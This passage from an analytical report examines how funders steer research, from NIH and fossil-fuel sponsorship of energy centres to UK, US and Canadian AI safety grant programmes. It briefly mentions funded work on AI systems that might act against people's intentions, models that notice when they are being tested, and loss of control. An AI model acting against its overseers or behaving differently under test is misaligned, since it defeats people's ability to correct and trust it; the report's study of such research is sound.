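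To answer the first question, Myers needed to compare grant winners with losers whose applications were just as good. The NIH's structure makes this possible. According to the online appendix to Myers's study, panels organised by scientific field judge the applications, while institutes organised by disease fund them from separate budgets. Suppose two applications get the same score, but one goes to an institute that can fund the top 20% of its applications this year and the other to an institute that can fund only the top 10%. One scientist may win and the other lose for reasons unrelated to the quality of their proposals. What the loser does next then gives a good idea of what the winner would have done without the grant.

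Applicants who won funding published more than comparable applicants who didn't, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both groups had applied, so a prior interest in the topic can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the biomedical literature discussed here that funding redirects research. But both the extra output and the change of direction faded after four to five years.

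The second question calls for a different method, because most scientists never apply. Myers combined three pieces of information about each call:

1. how much money the NIH had set aside;
2. how closely each scientist's earlier papers matched the topic;
3. which scientists applied.

If scientists whose work is far from the topic apply only when much more funding is available, the difference in money indicates how much they dislike changing direction. As an invented example, suppose that scientists already on the topic are as likely to enter a $2 million competition as scientists some distance away are to enter a $5 million one. It would then take about $3 million in extra funding to offset that distance. Myers's model also accounts for the additional applicants that a larger competition attracts, which lowers everyone's chance of winning.

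Larger budgets attracted more applicants, but similarity to the call had a much larger effect. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the results, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers (2020) estimates in *The Elasticity of Science* that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding to change their work by 30%, which is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Because this is an expected amount, the award itself would have to be even larger if applicants had only a one-in-four chance of winning. According to an abstract of the 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively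 small difference, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

Changes of 30% are common in Myers's data, even though very few scientists receive $4 million for making one. The most likely explanation is that scientists often change topics for their own reasons, without being paid to. The $4 million would then be the price of getting them to move in a direction someone else has chosen.

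Some of this apparent cost of changing topic may reflect a low chance of winning a grant. A scientist with no record in brain tumours might be happy to study them but assume that reviewers will prefer a specialist. To the extent that Myers's model doesn't capture this, the $4 million figure is too high, and a funder could redirect people more cheaply by telling reviewers to welcome newcomers. Myers also points out that funders almost never pay for the months a laboratory spends learning how to research a new topic, though grants cover the research itself.

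Myers's estimate suggests that small grants rarely redirect established scientists. The Schmidt Sciences programme mentioned earlier paid an average of about $370,000 per AI safety project. If the cost were proportional to the size of the change, which it probably isn't, that sum would pay for a change in topic of under 3%. Grants of this size will mostly go to scientists whose work is already close to the topic.

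Set-topic calls can still be worth funding. Myers found that they attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than offset the extra cost of getting people to change direction.

### Rejected applicants, foundations and patient groups

Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, studied a Swedish foundation's calls for proposals on set topics. They matched applicants with similar researchers who did not apply, then compared how far each group's work moved towards the topic after the call. Applicants' work moved further. But the work of rejected applicants moved about as far as that of funded ones, and differences in productivity didn't explain this.

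The result has two possible explanations. Suppose 50 people apply to a foundation's call, ten win, and all 50 shift equally far towards its topic. The call may have caused the shift, because writing a proposal makes people read the literature, find collaborators and work out a plan that they then pursue with other money. In that case, the foundation redirected 50 people while funding only ten. Alternatively, people may have applied because they were already moving towards the topic, in which case the foundation redirected nobody. Mancuso and Broström say that they have not definitively separated these explanations.

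Their finding also suggests that Myers's comparison of winners with losers could understate the effect of announcing the call, because it misses any shift that both groups make. The comparison measures only the effect of getting the grant.

Neither study covers a field in which one donor supplies most of the money. The Swedish researchers could presumably turn to other funders if they disliked the foundation's topics, but researchers in a field with one dominant donor have fewer alternatives.

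Public funding can also reflect private preferences. Hegde and Sampat (2015) studied lobbying by patient groups for rare diseases. Diseases with more lobbying tended to get more non-binding requests from Congress that the NIH pay attention to them, and diseases with more of these requests tended to get more NIH money. The groups may have lobbied hardest where the science was already promising, so the lobbying didn't necessarily cause the extra funding. The study tracks money by disease, so it doesn't show whether the scientists who received it had changed topic.

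Patient groups often have their own sponsors. Akl and Khamis cite a study of 68 cancer patient organisations in which three-quarters disclosed drug company funding. They also describe how the tobacco industry tried to influence the funders of an international report on second-hand smoke. A grant listed in a database as government money may therefore reflect a company's influence, although Akl and Khamis found no other studies of industry pressure on funding agencies.

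### What carries over to AI safety

Myers's dollar figures probably don't carry over to AI safety research. A biomedical laboratory that changes topic may need new equipment, staff and animals, while a computer scientist may need only a few months and a different dataset. Someone who studies the robustness of image classifiers can start attacking language models for much less than $4 million. The importance of similarity between topics is more likely to carry over. Even a generous grant may not persuade the same researcher to run trials in hospitals, which would require skills and contacts they lack.

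Changing topics should also be easier for people who haven't specialised yet. Myers studied scientists with a record of publications, whereas a new doctoral student has no established topic to leave. Funding for fellowships may therefore steer more research per dollar than funding for professors. The alcohol researchers' accounts fit this idea, since they described early grants and supervisors' introductions as influencing the rest of their careers, but nobody compared them with similar students who had other funding.

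A shift in research topic that fades after four or five years may be disappointing in cancer research, where problems last for decades, but in AI safety it could outlast the systems the researcher set out to study.

Researchers running clinical trials of cannabis in Canada depend on companies to supply it, much as AI safety researchers can depend on developers for access to models. The trials can't use cannabis from a shop, because retail products don't meet the required manufacturing standards. Grundy and colleagues found 72 papers about cannabis whose authors reported ties to the industry. Sixteen concerned cannabis as a treatment and ten concerned its safety or harms, so these ties did not entirely prevent research on harms. The study didn't compare these papers with independent research, and it can't show whether companies formed ties with researchers already interested in these topics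 or led researchers to change topics. AI researchers are better placed in one respect, because they can study models whose developers have released the weights.

The tobacco and soda cases are harder to apply to AI. A cigarette company gained nothing from proof that cigarettes cause cancer, because it couldn't sell a safe cigarette. An AI company can often retrain a model that is shown to fail and sell the improved version, so it has a commercial reason to pay for research on faults it can fix. The analogy with tobacco is closer for research that might support a ban, a delay or an expensive legal duty.

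Funders of AI safety research could repeat the Swedish comparison at little cost, because they already know which applicants they rejected and the applicants' papers are public.

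## Evidence from energy research at universities

Oil and gas companies pay universities to study climate change, a problem their products cause. Frontier AI companies are in a similar position when they support academic research on AI safety, so energy is in some ways a closer comparison than medicine, but there is much less evidence about it. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, Eaton and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 search of a large index of publications for abstracts that mentioned both funding and bias or conflicts of interest. Of the roughly 14,000 abstracts found, seven mentioned fossil fuels.

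### How energy centres write about gas

The main quantitative study, by Almond, Du and Papp (2022), is *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, which covers reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. They used public information about donors to sort the centres by their dependence on fossil fuel money. Centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received particularly large donations from the industry.

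A program called VADER then scored 1,168,194 sentences. VADER has a list of words with positive or negative ratings, and it combines the ratings of the words in a sentence into a score between −1 and +1. Almond and colleagues compared the scores of sentences that mentioned natural gas with those of sentences that mentioned renewables.

At the centres with the most fossil fuel money, sentences about gas were much more positive than sentences about wind or hydropower. They were about as positive as those in reports from the American Gas Association, a trade association. At centres less dependent on fossil fuel money, sentences about solar and hydropower were more positive than those about gas. These comparisons measure tone, so they don't show how many reports a centre wrote about gas.

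Jason Bordoff, who founded the Columbia centre, and the economist Geoffrey Heal dispute the findings in *Comments on Almond et al* (2025). They point out that VADER scores the whole sentence, not its attitude to gas, so it gives a very positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." VADER rated 68% of the centre's 1,556 sentences about gas as positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to gas in the same sentences, it rated only 24% as positive. About a third of the 1,556 weren't sentences but scraps of tables, page headers and references.

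These faults are serious, but they don't explain why the centres differ, because VADER presumably scores the other centres' reports wrongly too. Bordoff and Heal rescored only Columbia's reports. Their point about oil is harder to answer. The centres with less fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about oil than the others, although most of the sponsoring companies earn far more from oil than from gas.

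They also object that the centres study different things. Columbia's centre has written a lot about Russia cutting off Europe's gas, while many of the comparison centres concentrate on climate and sustainability, so their language would differ regardless of who funded them. If so, Almond and colleagues unintentionally measured choice of topic in part, and their result would be weaker evidence of biased conclusions. It would still be unclear why the company-funded centres study markets and geopolitics.

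According to Hiltner and colleagues, the anthropologist Bret Gustafson counted the topics of 82 publications from centres at Rice and Oxford funded by fossil fuel companies. Of these, 74 were about financial markets, geopolitical disputes or security, and five were about renewable energy. Gustafson had no comparison group, and the companies may have picked centres that already had these interests. The same may be true of the study of tone, since Almond and colleagues acknowledge that they have no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal note in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025).

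### What researchers have documented

Hiltner and colleagues found 35 publications on the fossil fuel industry's ties to universities, 14 of them academic. The other 21 were reports by students, staff and civil society groups, many of which called for the ties to end. Together, the 35 publications establish that the ties are common. One report traced at least $770 million in donations from six fossil fuel companies and their allied foundations to American universities between 2010 and 2020. Companies also endow professorships, and their executives sit on university boards.

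In a few cases, a company appears to have chosen a topic and then looked for an academic to write about it. In 1997, while appealing against $5 billion in punitive damages for the Exxon Valdez oil spill, Exxon paid a Harvard law professor to write about why such awards are inappropriate. Another professor said Exxon had called to ask whether a respectable journal might publish something on the subject. Courts later cited Exxon-funded articles. Exxon's approach looks more like redirection than anything in the energy centres' reports, although the Harvard professor may already have held that view.

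In their review, Hiltner and colleagues found little causal evidence that fossil fuel money biases research, and few detailed explanations of how it would do so. They also could not establish the full extent of the funding or how it has changed over time, partly because universities keep this information secret. Almond and colleagues asked energy centres at MIT, Harvard and Stanford for funding data, and all three refused. Emily Eaton, who co-wrote the review, spent more than three years trying to get basic funding records from the University of Regina, where she works, and succeeded only after going to court. Without the dates and amounts of grants, nobody can check whether a centre's research topics changed after the money arrived.

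### BP's contract at Berkeley

In 2007, BP agreed to provide $500 million over ten years for the Energy Biosciences Institute, run with the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois and a national laboratory. The company had a say in the research at three stages:

1. **Choosing the field.** BP announced that the institute would start with renewable fuels for road transport. Convenience Store News' *BP Grants $500M for Energy Biosciences Institute* lists the other subjects as turning heavy hydrocarbons into clean fuels, getting more out of existing oil and gas reservoirs, and storing carbon.
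2. **Choosing the projects.** An executive committee reviewed proposals and drew up a list. A news report on the campaign site Oil Watchdog (2007) gives BP one of the committee's nine seats, while CSPI's *Big Oil U*, from an American consumer group, gives it two of ten. Academics and public laboratory staff had a large majority either way.
3. **Approving the list.** A governing board then voted on the whole list at once. BP appointed four of its eight members. The board could also hire and fire the institute's director.

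Berkeley originally planned a board with a majority of university appointees. The university's spokesman, quoted in another report on Oil Watchdog, said BP felt that its half a billion dollars entitled it to "a measure of control".

The board could only accept or reject the committee's proposed projects as a group. If the committee proposed 30 projects and BP disliked one, BP's members could stop it only by stopping the other 29 as well, and only if a tied vote counted as a rejection. The committee might still leave out a project that BP was likely to dislike, and no rejection would be recorded.

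BP's choice of field probably mattered more than either vote. An engineer with a good idea for a battery had no reason to apply to an institute for biofuels. Determining whether the institute redirected the biologists who did apply would require comparing their work before and after 2007.

Other companies obtained stronger terms. Washburn (2010), in *Big Oil Goes to College*, analysed ten large contracts between energy companies and American universities. According to a summary by the American Association of University Professors, eight let the sponsors control the evaluation and selection of research proposals, and none required independent peer review. The Los Angeles Times (2010) noted that the universities immediately objected to the report. Contracts also show only what a sponsor is allowed to do, and a company that has chosen a partner whose research plans already suit it may never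 need to use this control.

### Influence without a vote at Princeton

BP had less formal power at Princeton, where it began funding the Carbon Mitigation Initiative in 2000 and eventually gave more than $56 million. Princeton told the climate news outlet Drilled that BP was not involved in selecting projects. But a 2026 investigation by Drilled and ProPublica, drawing on internal documents and interviews with the programme's founders, suggests that BP still got research it liked.

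BP wanted to know whether carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from sources such as smokestacks and buries it, could work. After receiving proposals from MIT, Stanford and Princeton, it picked Princeton's Robert Socolow and Stephen Pacala. Up to this point, BP had selected an existing research direction, since Socolow already favoured remedies that didn't rule out fossil fuels and had run a workshop on related ideas for the US Department of Energy in 1997.

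The programme divided its work roughly equally between earth science, carbon capture and policy. A document for the 2016–2020 renewal stated that the programme's job had always been to "invent a future where the fossil fuel industries have not disappeared". Socolow agreed in an interview that BP's money had probably depended on his support for keeping fossil fuels. Still, the Carbon Mitigation Initiative's *Twenty-third Year Report* (2024) includes work on tropical cyclones, low-carbon cement and the loss of oxygen in the oceans, which a funder with no interest in oil might also have supported.

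The programme's most influential product was a 2004 paper known as "Wedges", which set out 15 ways to limit emissions using technology the authors considered ready. Three involved carbon capture. Socolow told the reporters that the paper would probably not exist without BP's funding. If that is right, BP changed what the two scientists produced, but perhaps not what they worked on, since Socolow was interested in carbon capture before BP got involved.

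Public debate has focused more on the paper's content. BP's climate adviser commented on drafts and wrote his own version, adding language that cast doubt on basic climate science. The authors rejected that language but kept some of his other edits. They deny that BP "significantly shaped" the paper, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton researchers deny allegations that 2004 climate paper was ‘significantly shaped’* (2026).

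### Public money has its own priorities

Government funding changes with prices and politics, so it isn't a neutral baseline for judging what companies do. American federal spending on energy research rose steeply after the oil shocks of the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, when oil became cheaper and the Reagan administration wanted industry to pay for developing new technology. Prices and politics changed together, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

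Public research money can follow a local industry, as in the Canadian oil province of Alberta. Hiltner and colleagues cite a study of the national research council's grants for energy and environmental research at the province's two largest universities. Between 1999 and 2015, over 60% of the money went to research related to fossil fuels and 11.2% to renewable energy and conservation. The fossil fuel category includes carbon capture, so some of that money funded climate research.

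The political scientist Laurie Adkin, who worked on the study, attributes this pattern to the industry's influence on government priorities. But Alberta would probably have many petroleum engineers even if oil companies didn't lobby, and they would apply for grants in their own field. A comparison with universities in a province without oil would help separate the two explanations.

Companies can also use their own funding to influence public funding. According to a memo from a 2000 meeting between the Princeton scientists and their sponsors, the new programme would "help shape government research priorities". Some public schemes give companies a more direct role by favouring projects with an industrial partner. Hiltner and colleagues found reports of this in Britain and Canada. A company can then influence the topic of the whole project by paying part of the cost.

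### Would anyone else have paid?

Universities argue that company money made valuable research possible. Stanford University (2018) credits its Global Climate and Energy Project, which ExxonMobil and three other companies sponsored, with a resurgence in low-carbon energy research. It funded 100 major research projects, and the number of Stanford faculty working on energy rose from about 50 in 2003 to 200. A Stanford committee later warned that limits on fossil fuel funding could have an "inhibiting effect" on academic freedom (Stanford University, 2024).

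If nobody else would have funded this research, the companies did steer the agenda, and the universities are in effect arguing that this was good.

The growth in Stanford's faculty is only weak evidence of the companies' influence. The sponsors planned to spend $225 million in total, according to Stanford Bio-X. Spread over 15 years, that is at most about $100,000 a year for each of the 150 additional faculty members, since some of the money went to other institutions. That could support a doctoral student or two, but not a laboratory. Interest in clean energy was also growing elsewhere during those years, so judging the programme's effect would require knowing how many energy researchers similar universities added without one.

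The evidence from Princeton is mixed. Socolow's remark about "Wedges" supports the defence, but the 1997 workshop shows that the US government was already interested in burying carbon. Other funders might have paid for similar research, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

BP's funding of the Princeton programme was due to stop at the end of 2025, according to *Princeton’s Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* (Opperman, 2025). The researchers' later publications could be used to test the defence. If the same researchers find other money for the same topics, BP was less necessary than the defence implies. If they drop carbon capture but continue with ocean science, BP was probably keeping some of them on carbon capture, although they might also have lost faith in the technology.

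### Oil companies and AI companies as sponsors

Oil companies, like AI companies, have a commercial reason to prefer research on fixing their products to research on using less of them. Carbon capture, for example, would allow BP to keep selling oil. Such research can be well worth doing, but it could take up most of the agenda. The Princeton case suggests that this could happen because sponsors and researchers share a premise, without a sponsor rejecting any project.

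Frontier AI companies warn about their own products more openly than most companies do. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. They would have difficulty dismissing academic work on that risk as alarmist, the way oil companies once dismissed climate science.

But BP had also stopped denying climate change before it funded Princeton. In 1997 its chief executive publicly acknowledged human influence on the climate, while warning governments not to cut fossil fuel use too quickly. Admitting the danger gave BP a reason to pay for research on remedies it found acceptable. An AI company's warnings are therefore good evidence that it will support research on the danger, but much weaker evidence that it will support research on restricting its products.

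The comparison between energy research and AI safety research fails on access to evidence. Scientists can measure methane leaks from gas fields by satellite without asking the gas companies, but outsiders can't examine the inner workings of a closed AI model unless its developer lets them.

Better solar panels hurt oil companies but help solar manufacturers, so the manufacturers have a reason to pay for solar research. AI companies might likewise prefer to avoid research on slowing or limiting AI, but no comparable industry profits from it. That research therefore depends much more on governments and philanthropies than solar research does.

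## What government safety institutes ask academics to study

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The programme centres on two questions: how to stop AI systems from endangering collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. In both, the institute assumes that the systems will exist, and it doesn't ask for research on slowing or limiting AI through this programme.

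### The call for proposals

UK AISI was open about wanting to steer the field. It said on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, that it had deliberately chosen areas for the call that the safety community "currently underrates". It also wanted to attract people from other fields who had never considered the subject. *Our priority research areas* therefore breaks alignment into questions for particular disciplines, including computational complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography, and runs from the most theoretical to the most experimental.

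The questions for economists show how this works. In 2015, Gabriel Carroll studied an employer who doesn't know everything an employee might do. Under certain assumptions, the employer's safest contract pays the employee a fixed share of output. One assumption is that the employee can't do severe damage, for example through sabotage. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that nobody should assume this of an advanced AI system. It asks what arrangement would be best if the employer had to accept a less useful system to lower the chance of harm.

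Scientists mostly answer calls that resemble their earlier work, as Myers found, so UK AISI tried to bring its call closer to the work of other disciplines by describing its problem in terms they already used. An economist, for example, can work on that problem without learning how to train a language model.

The call also reflected the interests of the institute's own scientists. Many of the questions concern "debate", a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2018 paper that proposed it. UK AISI said some areas had more detail because its teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that this didn't make them more important. Still, an applicant could find a dozen specific problems about debate and far fewer about some other subjects. The government's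 apparent preference may partly be that of a small research team, and it could change with the staff even if policy stayed the same.

### How 800 applications became 60 projects

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and announced 60 awards in February 2026. The selection had two stages:

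1. Institute researchers, called research sponsors, judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the strength of the team. At most 13% got through.
2. The sponsors spent several weeks helping the shortlisted applicants revise their plans and budgets. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. About 59% of these applicants won.

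The institute's staff therefore had the most influence at the first stage, when most applicants were rejected. They could also steer research at the second stage without rejecting anyone, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists research scope, objectives and methods among what sponsors could help refine. The 41 shortlisted applicants who were rejected would make a useful comparison group, like the rejected applicants in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study.

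UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* included an applicant's fit with the needs of industry or regulators in its test of practical use. That may favour methods that developers can adopt, although the institute said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits.

The funding terms probably favoured people who already had a team. UK AISI recommended that projects last only four to six months if it funded them directly, and six to 24 months if the wider coalition did. The money could support a doctoral student during the project but not for a whole doctorate. Recipients report against milestones, usually speak to their sponsor every month, and are paid in arrears. They own their inventions, but the project gets a free licence to use them. Any limits on publication depend on the funder.

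### Who paid

The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million and reached £27 million by February 2026. Its backers include:

- **Public bodies:** UK AISI, UKRI, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures.

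Among backers outside the British government whose amounts are published, OpenAI contributed the most, £5.6 million, or about a fifth of the total. Because the backers pooled their money, the awards are imperfect evidence of what governments alone want. The guidance also allowed each backer to score applications by its own criteria.

OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed more of the vetted proposals to go ahead. The dates partly support this. Applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February, so the grant can't have shaped what people proposed. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average award was £450,000 and OpenAI's share paid for about 12 of them. If those 12 would otherwise have gone unfunded, OpenAI still changed what academics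 study, but it did so by expanding UK AISI's agenda.

The Alignment Project has not had a second round. In February, the government announced plans to open one that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). By August, UK AISI said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. An economist who took up alignment research on a two-year grant may therefore have to find another funder or return to studying auctions.

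### What the awards were for

The institute, its Canadian partner and recipients' universities have described ten of the projects in enough detail to sort them:

| Main subject | Projects |
| --- | --- |
| How training shapes a system's behaviour | A mathematical model of how misalignment arises; the data needed to capture people's honest preferences; more predictable training methods; corrective training after deployment; artificial physics data for testing theories of learning |
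| Economics and game theory | Rules and incentives for AI systems; guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Detecting failures | Whether models notice that someone is testing them; estimating the chance of very rare failures |
| Design of a safer system | "Scientist AI", which separates a part that proposes hypotheses from a part that checks them |

Most of this work is mathematical or computational. None of the ten projects studies what happens when, say, nurses or teachers rely on AI. But the ten are only a sixth of the total, and they aren't a random sample. UK AISI chose three of them to illustrate the range of its awards, and universities publicised others.

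The economics project is the most likely case of redirection. It is led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, whose earlier work the institute had cited as background to two of its questions for economists. They then won a grant to apply the same tools to AI. The call may have drawn them to a new problem, or they may already have been interested in it. Their publications before July 2025 would help to settle this. Even if the call did redirect them, it changed the application of their research much more than its methods.

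Other awards look more like selection of existing work. Stanford's Eva Silverstein had already co-developed the training method that her project will test. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, already had Scientist AI as its project. The group studying models' awareness of tests consists of three safety researchers at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany (ELLIS Institute, 2026). Their grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, so it may still expand work on the subject considerably. The project titles in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, such as *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment*, fit the call closely, but the titles don't establish whether the research is new or only its description.

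### Grants on harm to society

UK AISI's earlier programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, had a very different subject. It dealt with harm to infrastructure and society as people put AI to use. The institute announced it in May 2024, and more than 300 organisations and teams applied. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the 20 winners, each with a grant of up to £200,000. Sorted by title and the institute's summary, they divide roughly as follows:

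- Seven deal with AI in a particular setting, such as hospitals, courts or self-driving cars, or with accountability and learning from incidents.
- Four examine how AI agents behave in games, computer operating systems and telecom networks.
- Three concern workers or public services, and another three privacy or secure computing.
- Two concern disinformation.
- One is about how AI should make hard choices.

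Perhaps three, two on agents in games and the one on hard choices, would have fitted easily into the Alignment Project. The selection also differed, because outside academics did the early sorting that the institute's staff later did for the Alignment Project. UK research councils ran the review, and more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those before UK AISI made the final choice.

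British funding for formal and mathematical approaches is much larger. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. A computer would use a model of the world to check that a proposed action stays within set limits. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams working on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Other teams work on "sociotechnical integration", so the programme isn't purely mathematical.

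Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project total £86 million, while the systemic grants total at most £4 million. This ratio of more than 20 to 1 exaggerates the British government's preference, because companies and philanthropies supplied some of the £86 million and the programmes run for different lengths of time. It also leaves out ordinary research council grants, which may fund a lot of work on AI in hospitals or schools. But studies of people cost more than most computational work, so the gap in the number of studies could be even wider than the gap in funding.

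### From "safety" to "security"

The UK institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said at the time that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its three main grant programmes for academics straddle the change:

| Programme | Opened | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 2024, under the old name | Harm to infrastructure, workers, public services and information |
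| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Cyber-attacks, misuse, attempts to bypass safeguards, failures in critical systems |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | AI systems that might act against people's intentions |

Alignment received by far the most money after the renaming, and it is as close as any subject to what people usually mean by AI safety. The subjects therefore changed, but not simply from safety to security. Research on how AI affects institutions and working life was the clearer loser. UK AISI called the systemic grants "Phase 1", but in 2025 it encouraged unsuccessful applicants to take their ideas to the Alignment Project instead. Someone who had proposed to study AI in local government would have needed to recast the work as a problem of misaligned systems. Such applicants might change what they study, or only how they describe it.

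The ban on bias research probably affected academics less than one might expect. The institute issued the call for its systemic grants under its old name, and none of the 20 grants has bias or fairness in its title. However, it announced the grants under its new name, so it might have dropped such proposals at the last stage.

Timing alone can't show that the renaming caused the new priorities. AI agents were also improving quickly, the institute's scientists had their own interests, and outside backers were willing to pay for alignment research. A better test would compare the 82 shortlisted systemic proposals with the 20 winners and look for topics that disappeared between the panel's assessment and the institute's final choice.

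The Challenge Fund also shows how hard it is for a funder to tell whether it influences research. UK AISI's *Grants* required applicants to propose research that "would not otherwise occur", which is close to requiring that the fund steer research. But applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet this requirement, even if they could find another funder.

### The United States: new labels and cancelled grants

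American universities have received more safety money from the NSF than from the US safety institute, which mainly tests models and writes guidance. In 2023 the NSF opened Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund. It invited researchers to design machine learning systems that they could show to be safe with high confidence, including when conditions differ from those in training. Open Philanthropy's involvement makes it hard to tell how far the programme reflected the government's own preferences. The NSF already funded robustness research through ordinary grants, so some recipients could probably have done similar work without the programme.

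In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and gained the task of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The federal government remained interested in the technical problems of AI safety. A week before the Alignment Project opened, the White House had called for funding of similar research, as Transformer noted.

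A bigger change for academics came from the NSF. In April 2025 it said that awards on diversity or misinformation no longer matched its priorities, and it cancelled more than 1,000 grants that spring. The administration also proposed to cut the agency's budget by more than half, though Congress kept most of the budget. If AI safety is defined broadly enough to include misinformation, the NSF was steering the field by withdrawing money. Cancelling a grant may redirect researchers more strongly than a new call for proposals does, because a group that loses a grant still has salaries to cover. The American scientists who lost access to funding after working with colleagues in China tended to change topics too.

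Research on robustness or interpretability was a much less obvious target, but academics in those areas depend on the same agency. Even if nobody cancels their grants, uncertainty about the agency's budget could make an offer from a philanthropy or company more attractive.

### Canada and Singapore

Canada took the opposite approach to the United States on misinformation. Its C$27 million programme, run by the research organisation CIFAR for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, started with current and emerging risks and left the longer-term risk of human extinction for later. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) also reports that the programme's directors ruled out research on AI's environmental effects to keep the work focused.

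The awards largely follow that plan:

- The first ten grants, of C$100,000 each, covered subjects from foreign interference to chemistry laboratories run by AI, as announced by Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*.
- Two networks received C$700,000 each, for research on bias against dialects and on AI-generated evidence in courts, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*.
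- Four projects received C$165,000 each as Canada's part of the Alignment Project, as Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.
- Eight projects in the social sciences and humanities shared just over C$1 million. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes subjects including political persuasion, Indigenous governance and chatbots' displays of empathy.

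Six of the 24 awards concern misinformation, persuasion or fake evidence. The dialect network does the kind of bias research that the British government said its institute would not pursue. In 2025, a researcher who wanted to study bias in language models would therefore have had better prospects with the Canadian institute than with the British one, though both belong to the same international network of government institutes.

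The Canadian awards also show that one researcher can win funding under two different calls. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto won a place in the Alignment Project with a proposal on mathematical guarantees for groups of AI agents. A month later, Jin and a colleague won a social science award for a project to teach language models about institutions and cultural norms. Jin may simply have broad interests, but if each call prompted a proposal on a different one, the funders influenced which Jin pursued first.

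Canada's programme may also be harder to redirect after an election. The government signed an agreement with CIFAR in November 2024 that runs until March 2029, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The programme has continued under a new prime minister and a minister whose job includes promoting AI.

British and Canadian officials both give AI adoption as a reason for funding safety research. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said alignment research tackles it directly. Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the Canadian programme, called safety a "prerequisite" for adoption. A government that wants AI to be adopted has more reason to pay for research on making AI reliable than for research on doing without AI. It would still have reason to fund research on whether some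 uses are too dangerous to allow, because that evidence could protect public trust in the rest.

Singapore has influenced research priorities more by convening the Singapore Consensus than by making large grants abroad. Its safety institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, so government and academic safety research overlap there.

### How the awards compare with the Singapore Consensus

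*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a rough standard for judging whether governments fund the research experts consider urgent. It groups research priorities into seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models (which anyone can download), and loss of control.

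The British and Canadian awards described above total 50, counting each of the four joint projects once. Many deal with AI agents or loss of control. Judging by their titles or descriptions, none is mainly about AI-enabled cyber-attacks, biological or chemical weapons, or open-weight models. Eight concern misinformation, persuasion or fake evidence, which is not a separate policy area on the Singapore list.

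Governments haven't necessarily neglected weapons and cyber-attacks. Research on them can produce dangerous information, which is a reason to keep it in government laboratories, and UK AISI's own staff publish on cyber capabilities. The Challenge Fund's awards, which aren't among the 50, may also fill some of the gap. For image-based abuse, the Singapore list describes the science as fairly mature and adoption of existing tools as the main obstacle, so more academic grants might not help much.

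Timing also complicates the comparison, because the institutes made all 50 awards before the 2026 list gave societal resilience its own heading. UK AISI's first programme had funded 20 projects on that subject more than a year before the list, and the institute then put most of its academic money into alignment.

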